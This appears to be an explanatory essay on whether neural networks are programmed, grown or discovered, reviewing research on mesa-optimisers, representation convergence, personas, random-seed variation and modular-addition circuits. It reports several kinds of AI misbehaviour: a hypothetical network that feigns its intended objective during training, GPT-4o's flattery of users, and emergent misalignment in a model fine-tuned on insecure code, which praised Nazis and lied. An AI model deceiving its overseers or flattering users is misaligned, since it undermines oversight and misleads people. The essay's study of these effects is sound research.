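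The central idea of Kaznatcheev and Kording is the "deconstraint", a process that removes a constraint on evolution by letting one trait change without wrecking the others. For example, blood vessels grow towards tissue that signals a lack of oxygen, so if a mutation gives an animal a larger body, its vessels adjust automatically. If its genes specified every vessel separately, the animal would need many matching mutations at the same moment and would almost certainly die without them.

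Kaznatcheev and Kording find the same pattern in the history of neural networks. When Kording built networks in 2002, he had to work out the slope of the loss by calculus and write separate code for each. If the two did not match, the model was likely to fail. For example, the loss in the one-weight network is (2*w* − 6)² and the slope is 4(2*w* − 6). If a developer adds *w*² to the loss to discourage large weights, the slope becomes 10*w* − 24 and the best weight falls from 3 to 2.4. A developer who forgot to update the slope would still get 3. By 2022 Kaznatcheev had to write only the loss, because software derived the slope from it. Training is also a deconstraint, since it fits the weights to whatever architecture and data the developers choose.

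The comparison predicts that each such invention should make new ideas easier to try and more likely to work, which would help explain why the field sped up. It also predicts where to find the next such invention. If certain features nearly always appear together in successful papers, they probably depend on each other, and software that adjusts one to suit the other should make progress easier. Researchers should also expect networks to suit the kinds of problem the field has rewarded, and to share the field's blind spots.

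Kaznatcheev and Kording did not test these predictions quantitatively, though they point out that the archives of published papers would make it possible. They are also unsure what counts as a gene, and whether the evolving units are papers or the scientists who write them. Their predictions are about the whole field, so they don't help anyone predict what a particular network will do. But if training is development rather than evolution, then researchers select the networks instead of a blind process, and they can change what they select for.

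### What developers can do and growers can't

Developers can read every weight in a network, copy it exactly, and rerun the same input after changing a single weight. Olah counts access to all the weights as a major advantage over neuroscience. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that biologists cannot read the position of every atom in an organ, yet understand organs far better than anyone understands a language model. They accept that biology is older and has had far more funding. So far, access to the weights has let researchers run better experiments than biologists can, but it has not given them a better understanding of what they study.

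Developers can also repeat the growth, whereas a gardener can't replay last summer with a little more rain. The Apertus team could restart a failed run and compare trial runs on different data. But developers can't afford many full-scale runs, and small trials can mislead them, as the Apertus team found with its step size.

Everything a network is exposed to in training comes through data, graders and other models that its developers decided to use, whereas a plant is exposed to weather and insects that nobody chose. The developers can't read all the data, but they wrote or approved the rules for selecting it.

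The gardening comparison is weaker still because a seed differs from an untrained model. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025), the language-model researcher Martin Wattenberg describes planting a seed, watering it and weeding around it, and then asks "how on earth does that tomato plant work?" The gardener's ignorance is easy to understand, because the seed already contained the tomato's genes. A language model usually starts from random weights, so most of what it learns must come from the data. Olah acknowledged this at the Vatican in May 2026 when he said that AI systems are grown "on an enormous inheritance of human thought and speech", according to The Decoder's *At the launch of Pope Leo XIV's encyclical*. Developers did not write most of that inheritance, but they chose which parts to use.

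### How finely training can shape a network

Yudkowsky uses evolution as evidence that training can't reliably instil chosen goals. Evolution favoured organisms that left many descendants, but produced humans who care about other things, including ice cream. The AI researcher Quintin Pope disputed the parallel in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023), arguing that people form their values by pursuing many general goals, and that AI systems could follow a similar process, with plenty of human examples in their data. Later that year, Pope and Nora Belrose argued in *AI is easy to control* that developers have far more influence over a network than anyone has over an animal or a child, because they can adjust its internals directly.

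The arithmetic of training supports part of this. Training calculates a separate change for every weight, whereas natural selection keeps or discards whole organisms, and breeders and parents cannot make such precise adjustments. When the network that computes *w*·*x* + *b* trained on the input 2, a change in *w* affected the output twice as much as the same change in *b*, so the training loop moved *w* by 2.4 and *b* by 1.2.

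But this precision applies to the score on the training examples. Networks that fit those examples equally well can still differ on other inputs, as the versions of the two-weight network did. Fine control over weights gives fine control over behaviour only if the training examples also determine what the network does on other inputs, and researchers have to find that out by experiment.

Later critics of Yudkowsky have relied more on what developers do around training. Kraus notes that no engineer could pause evolution to try clever test cases and make changes, and that no evolving species had to be a useful product that complied with the law. Collier adds that networks learn from human text, and that chatbots' motives were not very alien when they acted against people's interests up to 2025. Flattery, for example, keeps users engaged. Collier also thinks the methods that curbed such behaviour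 might not work on much more capable systems.

Yudkowsky and Soares answer that people can see a problem without being able to fix it. The flattering version of GPT-4o gives some support to each side. OpenAI could withdraw the model, which no natural process could have done, but it had released it without intending the flattery.

### Breeding and the hidden grower

Trott has mixed feelings about "grown, not made". The verb "grow" can describe what a plant does or what a farmer does to it, so the phrase leaves room for the people who create language models. It also explains quickly how someone can create a thing without understanding it, but it doesn't identify what they fail to understand. Trott prefers to say literally that engineers know what they train a model to do and how they train it, but not always why it ends up doing other things, or how it does them. *Review of If Anyone Builds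 It, Everyone Dies*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly complains that readers of the book will remember the slogan but won't be able to explain how training could give an AI the wrong aims.

The double meaning of "grow" also makes it easy to leave out the developer, as "the model grew this way" does and "we rewarded the model for pleasing users" does not. Amodei's version avoids this by listing what developers choose, though its item on data, "the broad type of data they receive", is vaguer than the Apertus team's choices. Growing a network is also a choice of method. In Sequoia Capital's *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*, Eric Ho of the interpretability company Goodfire describes the aim of being able to design a network intentionally instead of just growing it from data.

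Selective breeding is a closer comparison than gardening, because breeders intend the general result but don't plan the details. A breeder who wants flat-faced dogs chooses parents with flatter faces in each generation, without knowing which genes are responsible. The dogs get flat faces but often have trouble breathing, which no breeder wanted. Such side effects occur partly because a single gene can influence several unrelated traits. Olah compares such genes to neurons that do several unrelated jobs, so that a change made for one job may disturb another.

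Some stages of training resemble breeding. In preference training, for example, the Apertus team chose helpfulness as the trait to select for, and training favoured the answers that scored highest on it. When OpenAI started rewarding GPT-4o for users' thumbs-up ratings, it was selecting for popular answers, but it also got flattery. A breeder may need many generations to remove an unwanted trait, whereas OpenAI had kept a copy of the earlier weights and could restore them.

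## The case that networks are discovered

People who say networks are discovered emphasize the problem more than the developers or the training process. Developers define a space of possible networks when they choose an architecture, but what training can find there depends on the task and the data. In the one-weight network, the equation 2*w* = 6 had the solution 3 before anybody ran the training loop. The sudden improvement in arithmetic that Olah noted in 2021 also fits this view, since researchers learned about it by testing finished models, much as they would learn the properties of a new material.

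### Training as search

A network with 8 billion weights, each stored in 16 bits, has 2 to the power of 128 billion possible settings. Training passes through only a tiny fraction of them.

Many different settings of a network's weights compute the same function from inputs to outputs. Swapping two neurons in a layer, together with their connections, leaves every output unchanged, so a layer of ten neurons has 3,628,800 equivalent orderings. Han, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Weight Space Learning*, point out that training therefore searches for a class of equivalent settings rather than a single best one. Two developers can find the same function with completely different weights, so if training discovers anything, it discovers the function rather than the weights.

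In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) consider what such a search might find. They define an optimiser as a system that searches through possibilities for ones that score well on an objective it represents internally. Training is an optimiser. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle well, but it is not an optimiser, because its designer did the searching. They think many trained networks are probably like the bottle cap, tuned to do their task well without any search of their own. But training could also find a network that does search, for example by comparing the likely results of several plans. They call such a network a "mesa-optimiser". No programmer would have specified its objective, which might differ from the training objective.

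"Risks from Learned Optimization" uses a maze to illustrate how a network could learn a goal its developers didn't intend. Developers reward the network for reaching a door, and every door in the training mazes is red, so a network that seeks doors and one that seeks red things earn the same reward. In a new maze with blue doors and some red objects, the network might go to a door, or it might go just as skilfully to the red objects.

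Hubinger and colleagues also gave a simple model of when training would favour a network that does its own searching. They measure searching in bits, and each bit halves the number of remaining candidates. Training has *P* bits to spend. It can spend them on tuning the network for each of *N* kinds of task, or on building a network that does *x* bits of searching whenever it meets a task. If building such a network costs *f*(*x*) bits, the total searching behind each task is

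(*P* − *f*(*x*)) / *N* + *x*.

Suppose building one bit of search into a network uses 20 bits that could otherwise tune it for particular tasks. With 10 kinds of task, each loses 2 bits of tuning and gains 1 bit of search. With 100 kinds, each loses only 0.2 bits and still gains 1. Varied tasks therefore favour networks that perform search.

This argument was theoretical. Hubinger and colleagues wrote in 2019 that the systems of the time did not produce dangerous mesa-optimisers, and they had no experiment to show that later ones would. Their account also gives developers more influence over the result than the word "discovery" suggests. Because training takes small steps, it can find only networks reachable through a series of improvements, and it tends to favour simple ones. A different training method might find a different network in the same space. The developers also built the mazes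 so that all the doors were red.

### What makes a find a discovery

Something isn't a discovery just because it belongs to a space of possibilities. With 26 letters and a space, there are 27^500,000 possible strings of half a million characters, including every novel of that length that could be written. Yet we say that Jane Austen wrote *Pride and Prejudice* rather than discovered it. Searching the space step by step, as training does, doesn't make the result a discovery either, because a novelist revising a draft does the same.

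A better test is whether independent searchers arrive at the same thing. Newton and Leibniz both arrived at calculus, but if Austen had not written *Pride and Prejudice*, nobody else would have. Another test is whether the thing's properties depend on the searcher's choices. A mathematician looking for the next prime after 13 can choose the method but will always get 17, whereas Austen could have let Elizabeth Bennet marry Mr Collins.

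These tests can give different answers. A theorem is still a discovery if only one person ever proves it. Two cooks who follow the same recipe will bake the same cake, but they haven't discovered it, because somebody chose the recipe. Agreement between searchers is therefore good evidence of discovery only if they made different choices. The most important question is whether different choices would have led to the same result.

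The one-weight network passes, at least for the starting weight, because training reaches 3 wherever it starts. The two-weight network fails because its answers to new inputs depend on its starting weights. For large networks, researchers have to compare models that different people trained in different ways.

### Do separately trained networks agree?

Most of this research compares representations, the lists of numbers that a network computes as it turns an input into an output. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposed that as networks improve, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's idea of an ideal reality behind what we perceive.

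Two networks' lists of numbers can differ in length, and the tenth number in one does not correspond to the tenth in the other. Researchers therefore compare which inputs each network represents similarly. Huh and colleagues used 1,024 Wikipedia pictures with their captions. For each picture, they found the ten other pictures that a vision model placed closest to it, and for its caption, the ten other captions that a language model placed closest. If two of the ten pictures belong with two of the ten captions, the item scores 0.2, and the average over all items is the score for that pair of models. Identical representations would score 1 and unrelated ones about 0.01.

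Among 78 vision models, those that could do more tasks were more alike. Language models that predicted text better also agreed more with vision models, although they had learned only from text. But the score for this agreement reached only 0.16, meaning that a language model and a vision model shared fewer than two neighbours in ten. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a real difference.

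"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" proposes three explanations for why different networks represent data more similarly as they become larger and more capable. Fewer networks can do many tasks well than can do one task well, so training on more tasks leaves fewer solutions to find. A larger network is more likely to be able to represent the best solution, and training favours simple solutions over complicated ones.

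Huh and colleagues also showed mathematically why pictures and text might lead to the same place. They imagined a world in which every event has exactly one picture and one description, and networks that learn which observations tend to occur close together. For two observations *a* and *b*, the similarity that such a network learns approaches, up to a constant,

log [*P*(*a*, *b*) / (*P*(*a*) *P*(*b*))],

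which compares how often *a* and *b* occur together with how often they would do so by chance. If two colours each appear in 10 per cent of scenes, chance would bring them together in 1 per cent. If they actually appear together in 2 per cent, the ratio is 2. In the imagined world, we would get the same ratio by counting pictures or by counting descriptions, so a vision model and a language model would learn the same similarities. Real captions leave out most of what a picture shows, and Huh and colleagues concede that no picture conveys a sentence like "I believe in the freedom of speech".

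### Chance, crowding and captions

Large networks can look alike by chance. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that some similarity measures give higher scores to longer lists of numbers, even when the lists are unrelated. Networks with more layers also offer more pairs of layers to compare, which makes a high score by chance more likely because researchers usually report the best match. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the captions among the pictures and counted only the part of the real score above the 95th percentile of the shuffled scores.

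The correlation between a language model's ability and its agreement with vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for a measure that uses all the similarities at once, but stayed near 0.85 for the nearest-neighbour measure. Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks increasingly agree on which things are neighbours but not on how far apart they are. They named this weaker hypothesis after Plato's student Aristotle.

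Even the agreement on neighbours may be rather coarse. Two models can pick the same neighbour in a small collection because the collection contains nothing closer. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) enlarged the collection from 1,024 items to 15 million, and the score for one vision model and one language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. That is still far above chance, but the two models hardly ever chose the same neighbours. Given a picture of a car, the vision model may find another car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same model of car. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models kept their agreement as the collection grew. Koepke and colleagues also found that the trend towards more agreement levels off in recent language models.

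Poor captions may explain the levelling off. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, compared 21 language models with a recent vision model. On Wikipedia's short, noisy captions, agreement with the vision model correlated at 0.46 with the language models' scores on a general-knowledge test. On careful descriptions written by people, the correlation was 0.66, and it was still 0.59 after a language model cut the descriptions to a tenth of their length. Agreement did not correlate significantly with scores on a mathematics test. *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (2026) also reports that correcting for unreliable captions changes which models seem to agree most.

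With good captions, a vision model and a language model scored just above 0.3, compared with about 0.5 for two models of the same kind. But Herbst and colleagues used samples of 1,024 items, so their results mostly concern the broad categories on which Koepke and colleagues also found agreement. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025), however, reports that the two kinds of model also share subtle distinctions that match human judgements.

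Text models agree much more closely with each other. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied models that turn a whole text into one list of numbers, called an embedding. They trained a translator between two models' embeddings without ever giving it the same text in both forms. The translator had to produce embeddings that another network could not tell from real ones, preserve the similarities between texts, and recover the original embedding when translating there and back. On text like that used in training, it picked the right match from 8,192 candidates 82 to 100 per cent of the time, depending on the pair of models. On hospital records, the rate for one pair was only 1 per cent. Some training runs failed, so Jha and colleagues kept the best of several.

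The translator could not have worked if each model arranged texts in its own arbitrary way. But these models were not very independent. Three of them are built on the same older language model, BERT, and Jha and colleagues could match those three models' embeddings almost perfectly without translation. Huh and colleagues had a similar worry about the whole field. Researchers share tastes and hardware, and many want AI to resemble human thinking, so their networks may become alike for reasons that have little to do with reality. The choice of test data also matters, and *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that there is still no consensus on what the representations are converging to.

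Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, object that even close agreement between networks would not show that they are converging on reality, because they might only be developing similar useful structures. They borrow the philosopher Jerry Fodor's example of an internal state that responds to dogs but also to the occasional horse in bad light. These correlations do not settle whether the state stands for dogs or for anything that looks like a dog in those conditions, and neither would finding the same state in a second network.

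This objection counts against the Platonic conclusion, but networks could be discovered even if that conclusion is false. People invented the rules of chess, but they discovered that a king and rook can force checkmate against a lone king. Similarly, training might discover regularities in human writing that nobody put there on purpose, whether or not they reflect a deeper reality.

### Characters in the training text

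Some of those regularities concern people. In 2022 the pseudonymous writer janus described a language model that has been through only its first phase of training as a simulator. Depending on the prompt, it can produce the words of many different characters, including characters with opposite goals, and none of those goals is the model's own. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) credits janus and others with the idea and applies it to AI assistants. In this account, a model learns to imitate a huge range of real and fictional characters because it has to predict what they would say. Later training selects one character, the Assistant, and refines it.

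Much of their evidence comes from training that changed a model more than anyone intended. Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code in response to simple programming requests, and it began to express a desire to harm people. Marks and colleagues explain that a person who slips security holes into code is more likely to be malicious, so the training made a malicious character more likely. When researchers changed the prompts to ask for insecure code, the training no longer had this effect, because a helpful assistant would write insecure code on request.

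Researchers have found traces of these characters inside models too. Wang and colleagues identified a pattern of activity that strongly controls this kind of misbehaviour and also appears when the model processes quotations from morally questionable characters. Lu and colleagues found that a scale separating the Assistant from less assistant-like characters already exists in models before the later training. *A Case for Model Persona Research* describes personas as bundles of traits that go together in the training text and exist "latently" in a model.

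Developers discover the characters to the extent that the bundles of traits are real features of the trained network that nobody chose. Nobody at an AI company decided that insecure code should go with malice. The objection about novels applies here as well, since a typewriter can also produce the words of any character, but a typewriter has no tendency to produce malicious remarks after someone has typed insecure code.

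Developers can also change which characters are available to select. Tice and colleagues found that the finished assistant behaved better when the first phase of training included a larger share of text about well-behaved AI, and worse when it included more text about badly behaved AI. Marks and colleagues want to add stories about kinds of character that are rare in fiction, such as an AI that is comfortable with being switched off, and they describe Claude's constitution as partly an attempt to create a new type. Anthropic's shorter summary for general readers, *The persona selection model*, adds that the company trains Claude to be warm and conversational. Developers who write a character, put it into the data and train a model to play it are inventing that character more than discovering it.

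Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour its character explains. In one experiment, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue, rather than answer, a message in which a user promised to toss a coin and then ask for help with either a dice problem or a plan to poison a city's water, depending on the result. The model made the coin land on the side that led to the dice problem 88 per cent of the time, and on the other side 1 per cent. Before its later training, the model typically gave both sides about equal chances across many versions of the experiment. Later training had therefore affected more than the Assistant's own lines, which we would not expect if it had only selected a character to speak them.

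### Looking before release

A drug company that finds a useful compound in soil did not design the compound's effects on the liver, so it has to test for them before selling the drug. Developers who discover what their networks do are in the same position. If a network behaves harmfully, the fact that they didn't put the behaviour there may clear them of intending it, but it doesn't excuse a failure to look for it.

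The maze example shows why ordinary tests may not be enough. If every door in the maze is red, developers cannot tell whether a network has learned to find doors or red things, so they have to think of trying blue doors. Hubinger and colleagues also describe a harder case, in which a capable network with a different objective learns to behave during training as if it had the intended one. They argue that whether a network is an optimiser depends on its internal structure, not its behaviour, which gives developers a reason to examine that structure as well.

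Marks and colleagues think personas make this easier. If dangerous behaviour comes from familiar traits such as ambition or resentment, researchers know what to look for and have many human examples for comparison. Anthropic already checks its models for internal signs of traits such as deception before release. These checks could still miss a drive with no human counterpart, and Marks and colleagues expect that much more reinforcement learning would give such drives more opportunities to arise.

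The idea of discovery can also make restraint look pointless. If a dangerous network is there to be found, a laboratory that refuses to train it may only be leaving it to a competitor. This is plausible for broad abilities, since any laboratory that trains a large enough model on most of the public web will probably get one that sorts the world into familiar categories and can write working code. It is much less plausible for an assistant's character, because the measurements of convergence provide little evidence about goals or manners, and the experiments with personas show that changing the data can change both.

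Deciding not to train a network also affects whether it exists in the ordinary sense. An untrained network can't answer questions or break into computers, even if its weights are one of the possible settings. How long it stays untrained depends on whether other laboratories have the money, the chips and the desire to train it. The same would be true if networks were inventions. Hardly anyone would say that Alexander Graham Bell discovered the telephone, but it would probably not have been delayed for long if he had held back, because Elisha Gray filed papers for one on the same day in 1876.

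## Whether the developers' choices settle what is learned

Suppose developers train a network twice with the same code, data and objective, and change only the random seed. The software uses this number to generate the starting weights and the order of the training examples. People who think developers program a network through its data and objective should expect the two networks to behave alike, and so should people who think training discovers a solution fixed by the task. People who think networks are grown can expect differences, just as two tomato plants in the same bed grow differently. Researchers have run versions of this experiment many times since 2019. How alike the networks are depends on whether we compare their behaviour, algorithms or weights.

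### What twelve examples leave open

What a network learns is underdetermined when everything the developers wrote is compatible with several different results. These results can differ in the function the network computes, the algorithm it uses, or only its weights.

A network might approve or refuse loans on the basis of four yes-or-no questions, which have 2^4 = 16 possible sets of answers. If the training data cover 12 of them, the network can approve or refuse each of the other four without contradicting any example, so 2^4 = 16 different functions fit the data perfectly. With twenty questions, there are 1,048,576 possible sets of answers, and a million different examples would still leave 2^48,576 functions that fit.

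Even training data that cover every possible input don't determine which algorithm a network learns. Suppose a network takes four yes-or-no inputs, the examples cover all 16 combinations, and the right output is "yes" whenever an odd number of the inputs are "yes". One network might count the yeses and check whether the total is odd. Another might start from "no" and reverse its answer at every yes. Both give the right output in every case, so nobody could tell them apart by their outputs.

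Different sets of weights can also implement the same algorithm, because the order of the neurons in a layer doesn't affect the outputs. A network that counts with three neurons, for example, has 3! = 6 equivalent versions, one for each order of those neurons.

Users notice only differences in function. Differences in algorithm matter to researchers who want to explain a network or predict what it will do with new inputs. The order of the neurons rarely matters, except to a researcher who expects neuron 2 in one network to do the same job as neuron 2 in another.

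### Equal scores, different behaviour

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained 100 copies of the language model BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies started with the same weights, except in a small final layer that gives the answer, and were trained on the same examples in different orders. On new examples similar to the training ones, they scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent, and any two copies gave the same answer 93.1 per cent of the time on average.

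McCoy and colleagues then tested the copies on sentences that a model can judge correctly only by using grammar. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor", although the words are the same. On swaps like this, the worst copy got 0 per cent right and the best got 66 per cent, where guessing would give 50. The copies were much more consistent on five of the six main kinds of test sentence. On the remaining kind, the training data did not settle whether a model should analyse the grammar or just check that the second sentence reuses words from the first, since both methods work well on ordinary examples.

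*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes two groups among the copies, one that used grammar and another that treated a sentence roughly as a bag of words. It cites Juneja and colleagues, who found that the weights of the two groups lie in separate basins of low loss, with higher loss between them.

Some variation between runs comes from which questions happen to be in the test. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) reports 1,000 training runs for each of two sizes of BERT on another language task. The standard deviation of the smaller model's error rate was 0.80 percentage points on the test set, but would be an estimated 0.21 points on a test with unlimited examples. For the larger model, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so most of its variation reflected real differences between the trained models. A range from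 0 to 66 per cent is much too wide for the choice of questions to explain.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, looked for the same problem in other fields. They call a training procedure "underspecified" if it can return many networks that do equally well on fresh data from the same source as the training data. They trained networks that differed only in arbitrary choices such as the random seed, confirmed that the networks scored equally well on such data, and then gave them stress tests. These might compare results for different groups of patients, or change one detail of an input to see whether the output changes when it shouldn't. Networks with matching scores performed differently on the stress tests in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records.

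Underspecification differs from a more familiar kind of failure, in which the fault comes from the training data. In one study that D'Amour and colleagues cite, a network for diagnosing skin cancer relied heavily on the ink that doctors draw around suspicious lesions. The ink helped to predict the diagnosis in the training pictures, so a network from another run would probably learn to use it too. Developers can fix such a fault by changing the data. When a procedure is underspecified, each run can produce a network with different faults, and the ordinary score gives developers no reason to prefer one network to another.

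### Repeating the longest phase of training

McCoy's copies of BERT differed only in a short final stage of training. Since 2025 researchers have also repeated the much more expensive first stage. For *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, with nine new seeds for each size. Training mostly followed the same course whatever the seed, although a few runs departed from it.

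Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured how much models trained with different seeds differ in the probabilities they give to the next token. The models start out almost the same, because they all treat every token as about equally likely. They soon become more alike, then diverge sharply, and then slowly come together again. Larger models come together again faster, and the smallest never do. Models also agree more reliably on frequent words, and on grammatical words such as "the", than on rare words and words with more content.

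Test scores show a similar mixture. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports large differences on several benchmarks between eight seeds of a model with 1.3 billion weights. Substantial differences remained when every run saw the data in the same order and only the starting weights changed. But in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), three models with 3 billion weights, trained with different seeds, averaged 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 over a set of tests. A warm-up on artificial sequences raised this average by 1.7 to 1.9 points with every seed. On a test of grammar, however, the warm-up made one model 0.3 points worse and another 0.9 points better.

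Training data can affect a model's performance more than the random seed does. *ReScraper* (2026) trained a model with 400 million weights five times on each of two collections of web text prepared in different ways. The worst run on one collection scored 0.148, and the best on the other scored 0.145. Models trained the same way from different seeds can also have similar internal structure. In *Logic Before Language* (2026), the pattern of similarity between layers was almost the same across three seeds, with correlations above 0.99.

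For average performance, these results largely support the view that networks are programmed. A developer who chooses better data can expect a better model without worrying much about the random seed. But an average is weak evidence of how a model handles rare words or one point of grammar, and even weaker evidence of how it handles unusual requests, where dangerous behaviour may appear. The models were also small, because hardly anyone can afford to train a leading model several times just to compare the results.

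### Two ways to add on a clock

To compare algorithms, researchers need networks small enough to understand completely. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) used one that does modular addition, in which sums wrap around like hours on a clock, so three hours after 10 is 1. Their network added pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 112, wrapping around at 113, and trained on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. Each of the other 8,938 pairs could have any of 113 answers, so the number of functions that fit the training examples has more than 18,000 digits.

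At first the network memorised the training pairs and got most others wrong. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it got nearly all the others right too, and Nanda and colleagues worked out how it did so.

The network first places each number on a circle. The number *a* becomes the angle *wa*, where *w* = 2π*k*/113 for some whole number *k*, and the network stores the angle as its cosine and sine. It then adds the angles of *a* and *b* by multiplying and combining these values:

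cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*),

with a similar formula for the sine. Finally, for every possible answer *c*, it computes cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)). This is 1 if *c* is the right answer and lower if it is not.

A single circle leaves too little room for error, because with *k* = 1 the right answer scores 1 and the answer next to it scores 0.998. The network therefore adds up the scores from several circles with different values of *k*, called frequencies. Nanda and colleagues found that the network used frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If these count equally, the right answer scores 5 and its neighbour about −2. When the researchers removed these five frequencies, the network did no better than chance, but when they removed all the others, it did slightly better than before. The developers did not choose these five frequencies, which are one of about 3.8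 million possible sets of five from the 56 available.

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar networks to add numbers that wrap around at 59. They called the method above the Clock and reported that some networks used another, which they called the Pizza. It also starts by placing the numbers on a circle, but then takes the point halfway between them instead of adding their angles. All pairs with the same sum have their halfway points on one line through the centre. The network finds which line the point is on, much as we might see which slice of a pizza an olive is on. On an ordinary clock face, with 12 at 0°, three sums that come to 1 work out like this:

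| Sum | Angles | Clock: total angle | Pizza: direction of halfway point | Pizza: distance from centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 + 1 | 0° and 30° | 30° | 15° | 0.97 |
| 10 + 3 | 300° and 90° | 390°, the same as 30° | 15° | 0.26 |
| 8 + 5 | 240° and 150° | 390°, the same as 30° | 195° | 0.71 |

The directions 15° and 195° are opposite ends of the same line. The Pizza is weak on numbers on opposite sides of the clock, such as 1 and 7 or 2 and 8, because their halfway point is the centre, where all the lines meet. The network makes up for this by using several circles. Zhong and colleagues recognised the Pizza in one network partly by this weakness, because the network's outputs favoured its answer less strongly when the two numbers lay nearly opposite each other on a circle. Within each circle, the Pizza formula accounted for 99 per cent of the variation in that network's outputs, and the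 Clock formula for about 75 per cent.

The architecture strongly influenced which algorithm the networks learned. The Clock requires multiplication, which attention can do, while the Pizza needs only operations that ordinary layers do easily. When Zhong and colleagues gradually increased attention, networks switched from the Pizza to the Clock, and wider networks switched at higher levels of attention. Some networks used neither algorithm. By a strict measure, only 34 per cent of the one-layer networks arranged the numbers in circles, although all of them answered the test pairs perfectly. The developers' choices therefore affected the algorithm, but developers don't normally set a network's width in order to choose a method of addition.

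Researchers have since disputed how different these algorithms are. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of one general method. Each neuron responds to a group of answers that are close together on its circle, and the right answer is the one where many groups overlap. Similarly, 10 is the only number below 91 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and of 10 when divided by 13. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, examined two networks that Zhong and colleagues had published, one of them a supposed Clock, and found the halfway points of the Pizza in both. They argue that the Clock is possible but doesn't arise naturally in training.

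If they are right, the results of training vary less here than they first appeared to, which supports the view that networks are discovered. But they also found a different arrangement, shaped like a doughnut instead of a disc, in networks that receive the two numbers side by side. Whether all these networks share an algorithm depends on how much detail we include in its description.

### What training prefers

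Many functions were available to Nanda's network, but it learned the right one with every seed the researchers tried, so the result was not luck. The training procedure included weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at each step unless the updates from the data counteract it. A table of memorised answers needs larger weights than a method that works for every pair, so weight decay gradually removed the memorised answers. Without weight decay or a similar pressure, the network never made the late switch to the general method.

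A developer's preference can settle what the data leave open, as the two-weight network shows. Any weights for which 2*w* + *b* = 6 fitted its one example, so the result depended on the starting weights. If the developer adds a very small penalty on *w*² + *b*², training ends close to *w* = 2.4 and *b* = 1.2 from every starting point, and the output for the input 10 is always about 25.2. This consistent result can still be wrong. If the developer wanted the network to triple its input, the right answer is 30, and the network will now get it wrong whatever its starting weights.

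Researchers can sometimes use such regularities to make predictions. An induction head is a small mechanism in a language model that continues a repeated sequence by copying what came next the last time. Developers don't write these heads into the model, but the timing of their appearance is regular enough to fit with three parameters. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) gives the number of training updates before they appear as *e*^α · *B*^β · *C*^γ, where *B* is the number of texts in each update, *C* is their length, and the researchers estimate α, β and γ from earlier runs. They also repeated six set-ups with extra seeds to measure how much the timing varied.

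### Insecure code and malicious answers

Developers' choices in training can also produce results that nobody wants, as in an experiment with insecure code. In 2025 Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security hole. The user had not asked for the hole, and the assistant never mentioned it. In one request, reprinted in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the user wants a form where people can enter a short biography, their location and a website.

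Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code. When they asked it about things unrelated to programming, it sometimes praised Nazis, lied about facts or gave dangerous medical advice. They called this "emergent misalignment", meaning that training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour had led to many others. About 20 per cent of the model's answers were misaligned on eight questions that they chose afterwards because the answers were interesting. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) gives a rate of 6 per cent on 48 questions that Betley's team had fixed in advance. The lower figure is the better estimate of how often the model misbehaved.

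In one control, models trained on secure code did not become misaligned, so further training on code was not enough to produce the effect. In a second, the users in the data asked for insecure code, for example to test a security scanner, and the models again did not become misaligned.

None of the 6,000 examples concerned Nazis or medicine, so the data were compatible with a model that writes insecure code but is otherwise unchanged. People who knew the field expected a result closer to that. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) note in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* that experts surveyed before publication failed to predict the actual result.

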